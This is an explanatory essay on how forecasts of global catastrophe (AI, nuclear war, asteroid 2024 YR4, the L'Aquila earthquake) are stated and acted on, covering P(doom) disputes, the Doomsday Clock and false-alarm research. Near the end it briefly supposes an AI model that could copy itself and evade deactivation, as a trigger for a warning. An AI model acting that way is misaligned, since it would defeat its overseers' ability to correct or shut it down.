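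Other warnings combine several outcomes. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, AI problems would disrupt normal life because people were dead or enslaved, or because of damage such as a major war (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Anyone who remembers only "20% within a year" will think he was forecasting extinction.

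Many critics want people to stop stating probabilities altogether. Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because it isn't based on any measurement. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence that don't exist, and that researchers can warn people without one. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance at 10–20%, said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

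In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out that Tetlock's way of testing forecasts, setting a deadline and waiting, is no use if the event is everyone's death. People also make predictions for reasons other than accuracy, such as conversation or attention, and Harford worries that AI draws attention away from nuclear war and pandemics. Most importantly, an accurate number can still leave people unprepared. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would meet it.

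That last objection applies to Hubinger's post. GDN Online noted that he didn't explain how AI might kill everyone. A reader or government that fully believed the 10% still couldn't tell whether to worry about engineered viruses, cyberattacks or something else. Checking forecasts is difficult but not impossible, as Harford accepts, because AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters that people would survive and could count.

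Before this dispute, Scott Alexander answered critics of such numbers by arguing that vague words hide disagreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he imagines an expert who calls a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or another galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but nobody thinks all three are equally likely. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% one, and "unlikely" could mean either. Alexander adds that a probability isn't a claim to knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a biased coin when nobody knows which side it favours.

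Words alone can hide a large disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe. In the 2023 debate between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI, the sceptics put the chance of disaster at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%. Both sides could have signed a statement that there is "a small but serious chance" of disaster, and the public would never have learned how far apart they were. Budescu's experiments also show that people who see only words supply their own probabilities, usually ones the author didn't mean.

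Alexander is less convincing on how the public interprets a number. Forecasters may know that 20% can be a loosely held opinion, but Valentine thinks most people assume that an expert used an established procedure to reach it. Valentine's suggestions all have drawbacks. A researcher can explain that no good model exists and then give a figure, but people will quote the figure alone. Replacing the figure with words loses the estimate, and refusing to answer conveys almost nothing. Quoting a survey of researchers is accurate but doesn't give the speaker's own view.

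Of these, the survey seems best for a general audience, provided the sentence shows how much the respondents disagree. Readers are unlikely to mistake "Estimates range from about 0.1% to 20%" for a measurement. A researcher who wants to give a personal figure can put it next to that range.

A forecast also needs the date it was made. Harford reported AIRO's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, while the launch announcement gave 6%. The dashboard changes weekly, so both figures may have been correct at the time.

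### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known warning of global catastrophe, does not give a probability. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published it since 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight, moved back to 17 minutes in 1991 as the Cold War ended, and moved from 89 seconds to 85 in January 2026, the closest it has ever been. A board of experts sets the clock after considering nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and technologies such as AI.

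Pinker criticized the clock in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. It was set at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and at five minutes in the much calmer year of 2007, which is hard to defend if the setting measures danger. He also quoted the *Bulletin*'s founding editor, who hoped to save civilization by "scaring men into rationality", as evidence that the clock was a political stunt. Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk, has objected that combining so many threats can leave people feeling helpless.

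Defenders of the Doomsday Clock say that it is a metaphor and was never a forecast. The board judges whether the world has become safer or more dangerous since the last setting, and the Cuban missile crisis was over in 13 days, before the board could meet. The clock also gets worldwide coverage every January, which no forecasting tournament gets.

That is a reasonable defence of the clock as a way of getting attention, but the clock doesn't show how large the risk is. A four-second change could represent a slight increase or a doubling, and readers can't tell whether the board was more worried about missiles or the climate. Because the clock has no deadline or probability, no outcome could show that the board was wrong. People who state their P(doom) can at least see whether they disagree.

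### One forecast, written twice

The 2024 study of nuclear risk by Williams and colleagues contains nearly everything a public warning needs. A careless summary might be:

> Experts warn that there is a serious possibility of nuclear doomsday in the coming decades.

A reader can't tell what "doomsday" includes, when it might happen or how likely it is, and would never guess that another skilled group was much less worried. A better version is:

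> Nuclear weapons could kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before the end of 2045. In a 2024 study, 110 nuclear specialists put the chance of this at 5 in 100, and 41 forecasters with excellent records on short-term questions put it at 1 in 100. These figures are the middle answers in each group, and they are judgments because no nuclear war on this scale has ever happened. The specialists thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk and that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it.

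Few newspapers would print all of that, and the Hubinger case suggests that the number will be quoted without any detail that can be separated from it. The forecasters should therefore write the short version themselves, with the event, the date and both estimates in one sentence: "Nuclear specialists see a 5% chance, and top forecasters a 1% chance, that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people by 2045."

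## When do people act on a warning, and what do false alarms cost?

A reader can understand that nuclear specialists see a 5% chance of disaster by 2045 and still do nothing about it. Since the 1950s, social scientists have studied why people act on some warnings and ignore others, mostly warnings of floods, storms and industrial accidents. They have found that people need to know what to do as well as what the danger is. The evidence on false alarms is mixed, but they probably do some harm.

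### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US government. To act on a warning, a person has to hear it, understand it, believe it, accept that it applies to them, decide what to do and manage to do it. People can drop out at any of these six steps. One person takes a flood warning to mean ankle-deep water, and another decides to leave but stays to look for a missing pet. If 90% of the people who reached each step got through it, only 53% would act.

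Before acting on a warning, people check it with others. They phone relatives, turn on the television and look at what the neighbours are doing. Researchers call this milling, and according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), it happens with every kind of hazard and every way of delivering a warning. Families also tend to wait until everyone is together before they leave. In the past emergencies Mileti and Sorensen compared, a median of 38% of people first heard the warning informally, so a warning has to stay accurate when people repeat it. Within two weeks, people were repeating Hubinger's forecast about AI without its deadline.

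A warning works best if it covers the hazard, the place, the time, the source and what to do. Mileti and Sorensen recommend being very specific, for example by saying "ground higher than the top of City Hall", because "Get to high ground" leaves people guessing. No single source is credible to everyone, so they suggest that officials, scientists and a group such as the Red Cross issue the warning together. The National Academies review describes research on American phone alerts, in which telling people what to do and how much time was left had a large effect on whether they understood and believed the advice.

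Most forecasts of global catastrophe include no advice on what to do. Hubinger's post included none, but Samotsvety's October 2022 update told readers to leave major cities if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. A household can do very little about many risks, so warnings about them should be addressed to someone who can do more, such as a health minister or the head of an AI company.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

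Mileti and Sorensen call it a myth that false alarms make people ignore later warnings (the "cry wolf" effect). They report that about 70% of hurricane evacuation warnings were false alarms, yet people in the affected areas were still willing to leave. They do expect trouble if false alarms are frequent, unexplained and expensive to respond to. Officials' fear of false alarms can also be dangerous. After ordering evacuations for Hurricane Allen that proved unnecessary, several local governments held back from ordering them for Hurricane Alicia in 1983 because they feared being wrong again.

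LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested the effect in an experiment with 388 students and analyzed the results for 354 of them. Each student managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most students got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting whenever the chance of frost reached a threshold that varied between groups.

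| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Students trusted the forecasts slightly more when there were fewer false alarms. On a six-point scale, average trust rose from 2.33 at the lowest threshold to 2.76 at the highest. Students were most willing to follow the advice at the middle two thresholds. At the 40% threshold, their choices matched the advice no more often than you'd expect by chance from students who hadn't received any.

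The journal article *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found that telling students the probability of frost helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold for advising action from a 20% to a 30% chance of frost made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability at the 20% threshold raised compliance and cut the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, compared with $920 for perfect decisions.

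*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from another game about costly precautions. People took precautions more often when they saw probabilities than when they got a recommendation alone, and giving them both kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the probabilities led to the recommendation was not a good substitute for giving the probabilities.

These experiments involved small stakes, and LeClerc's false alarm rates ranged from 53% to 68%, while warnings of global catastrophe could be wrong 99% of the time. Evidence from real disasters covers larger stakes but is harder to interpret.

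In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. With other measured factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is the most worrying evidence because it measures casualties rather than opinions. But the study was observational, so areas with more false alarms may differ in ways the analysis missed.

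Survey findings conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that a county's actual false alarm rate predicted how people responded to tornado warnings, but did not predict how many false alarms they thought there had been. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and disputed the idea that false alarms make the public complacent. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if people stopped responding after a few, hardly anyone would still take shelter.

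More recent evidence suggests that people do learn from false alarms. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) found in an experiment that farmers lowered their opinion of a forecast's accuracy after a false alarm. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, in Washington State, where emergency sirens had gone off by mistake several times. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

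On balance, a team that repeatedly raises false alarms should expect to lose some of its audience. It can probably limit the loss by explaining afterwards why nothing happened and by giving the probability beforehand, since people who heard "a 5% chance" have less reason to feel misled than people who heard "leave now".

### Why a good warning can usually be wrong

A precaution costs money whether or not the disaster comes. If it costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of disaster *p* satisfies

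*p* > *C*/*L*.

(The earlier rule for raising an alarm counted only the cost of false alarms. When *p* is small, the two rules give almost the same answer.)

In the salting game, *C*/*L* is $1,000/$5,000, or 20%. Following advice that used 20% as the threshold for salting was the cheapest strategy, even though 64% of the advice to salt was wrong. Following the program with the fewest false alarms cost $15,000 more, because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

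The threshold for acting on a warning of catastrophe can be much lower. Suppose a stockpile of masks costs $10 million and would prevent $50 billion of losses in a severe pandemic. It is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 0.02%, so even a warning that is right only once in 1,000 times (0.1%) would justify the purchase.

The same rule shows why the disagreement about London mattered. A person who stayed for the month lost about ten hours of expected life under Samotsvety's estimate, and almost a week under Scoblic's, which was 15 times higher. The lost work and inconvenience of leaving for a month could easily outweigh ten hours of life, but it is much less clear that they would outweigh a week.

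Disagreement between forecasters matters less when all their estimates are on the same side of the threshold for acting. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Both medians would justify a precaution with a threshold of 1%, but only the experts' median would justify a precaution with a threshold of 5%.

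The rule is less useful for extinction, because if *L* is treated as almost unlimited, practically any probability justifies practically any expense. Governments still have to choose between precautions, since money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. When deciding whether to act on a warning, they should also count the trust they could lose, because people may ignore the next one.

### The asteroid that might have hit Earth in 2032

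Astronomers had a chance to apply agreed thresholds in 2025. On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, which is big enough to destroy a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that the monitoring centres published a possible impact date of December 22, 2032, as soon as astronomers announced the discovery.

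Astronomers rate asteroid threats from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the probability of impact with the asteroid's size. Almost every asteroid they track scores 0. By January 27, asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of impact had passed 1% and it had reached level 3, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper about a search for older images of the asteroid. No asteroid had scored above 2 since Apophis in 2004.

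The 1% mark was also the agreed threshold for a formal notice. On January 29 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first such notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the chance at 1.3%. The notice went to the United Nations, which could pass it on to governments, and to a group of space agencies that plans responses to asteroids. In early February, IAWN decided to issue another notice if the chance rose above 10%, the threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1%. It would also report if the chance was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April.

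Asteroid 2024 YR4 was soon in the headlines. On January 30 the Planetary Society published Howells (2025), *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, which put the chance of impact at about 1% and reported that none of the other 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance.

The probability peaked at 3.1% in February. Large telescopes then measured the orbit more precisely, and on February 24 IAWN announced that the probability had fallen to 0.004%.

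It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth to rise and then suddenly fall as observations improve, even though its path hasn't changed. Suppose early observations show that an asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, and Earth is somewhere on that line. If every point is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths, and if Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. When the line shortens again and no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

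So the 3.1% forecast wasn't a mistake. If such forecasts are well calibrated, about 97 in 100 should end with a miss. IAWN's first notice gave a probability of 1.3%. If that forecast was well calibrated, possible future estimates had to average out to 1.3%, so the chance of the estimate ever reaching 10% was at most 13%.

After the all-clear for Earth, the asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and an impact there might have endangered satellites. Astronomers didn't expect to see it again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reported that the asteroid would miss by more than 20,000 kilometres.

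### What AI and nuclear warnings lack

Asteroid astronomers share a scale that accounts for both probability and size. Forecasters of AI disasters have no such scale, and their thresholds range from 50 deaths to human extinction.

Asteroid warnings also have a recognised source. Three centres calculate the probability of an impact, mostly from the same public observations, and IAWN issues the formal notices. Anyone can publish a probability of nuclear war or AI catastrophe, and nobody has the job of giving the all-clear. Some of the best evidence about nuclear danger is secret.

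The biggest difference between asteroid and AI warnings is how quickly forecasters can find out whether they need to worry. The asteroid's chance of impact fell from 3.1% to 0.004% within weeks. The two sides in the 2023 debate about AI found no short-term question whose answer they expected to settle much of their disagreement. If forecasters had issued a notice whenever the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 passed 1%, the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% would have triggered one in 2022, and it might have stayed in force for decades.

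Astronomers were also fortunate to get the answer before the asteroid faded. If the chance of impact had still been 3%, they would have expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, which would have been too late to prepare a deflection mission, according to *2024 YR4*.

Forecasters could still adopt the practice of deciding in advance what would trigger a warning. For example, an AI forecasting group could promise to issue a warning if an independent evaluator found that a model could copy itself and evade deactivation. The group should also say what evidence would make it withdraw the warning.

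### False reassurance in L'Aquila

An all-clear can be deadly if the evidence doesn't support it. Small earthquakes had been hitting the area around the Italian city of L'Aquila since October 2008. On March 31, 2009, a government commission of experts met to assess the danger, and people got the impression that there was little to fear. Six days later, an earthquake killed 308 people.

In 2012 a court convicted six experts and an official of manslaughter for playing down the risk, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The University of Groningen's *Disaster management principles widely ignored after the L'Aquila earthquake 2009* (2019) reports that an appeal overturned the verdict in 2014. (The appeal court cleared the experts but only reduced the official's sentence.)

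No one can know how many people died because of the reassurance. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, the charges covered roughly 30 deaths, about a tenth of the total. The Local's *Anger in Italy as judge blames L'Aquila quake victims for own deaths* (2022) reports a ruling that some of the victims were 30% responsible for their own deaths because of "rash behaviour". Maria Grazia Piccinini, whose 25-year-old daughter died, responded that she "was reassured, just like everyone else". Other people did take precautions, and PreventionWeb's *Ten years after the 6 April 2009 L'Aquila earthquake* suggests that the toll could have been much higher if strong tremors shortly before the main earthquake hadn't alerted them.

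The experts could have given useful advice without predicting the earthquake, which nobody could have done. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a deadly earthquake that week to 1 in 1,000. To be honest with the public, the experts would have had to explain both that a deadly earthquake was very unlikely and that it was sensible for someone in a weak building to spend a night elsewhere after a strong tremor.

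### Who should hear first?

Mileti and Sorensen advise officials, "when in doubt, warn". If officials keep quiet, unofficial accounts tend to come out anyway, and people stop trusting the officials. Failing to warn can also be expensive, as when an American jury awarded $16.2 million in punitive damages to 65 residents who had received no warning about the hazards of a dioxin spill.

Officials often keep quiet because they fear causing panic. Mileti and Sorensen found that panic is very rare, and happens only when people are trapped, face immediate death and can't all escape in time. But that finding comes from physical disasters. A public warning that hackers could empty bank accounts might start a run on the banks, and each customer who withdrew their money would be acting sensibly.

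The case for secrecy is stronger when a warning would help someone cause the disaster. The same worry limited the 2022 tournament's questions on pandemics. A team that learned how to make a virus more lethal should tell the laboratories and agencies that can prevent misuse, but keep the method out of any public warning. It may still be able to publish the probability of a disaster and advice on what to do.

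A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it, as when a famine warning brings food aid in time or a warning leads a laboratory to make repairs. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by giving two probabilities, such as 5% if nobody acts and 1% if the laboratory makes the repairs. A warning can also make the danger worse. If a government announces that its rival is preparing a nuclear attack, both sides may put their forces on alert. In that case, a private message to the two governments is probably the better first step.

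The recipient of a private warning may prefer to keep it secret. Mileti and Sorensen imagine a geologist who learns that a volcano will probably destroy a town within 20 years. Property developers and hotel owners might not want anyone to know. An AI company that hears of a fault in its best-selling model has a similar reason to stay silent.

A team with a warning could reasonably tell another expert team first, to check for mistakes, and then whoever can reduce the danger. It should also tell a regulator or someone else with no stake, and set a date for going public before it sends the first message. If people need to protect themselves, that date should leave them enough time. If missiles are already in the air, the team should skip these steps and warn everyone at once.
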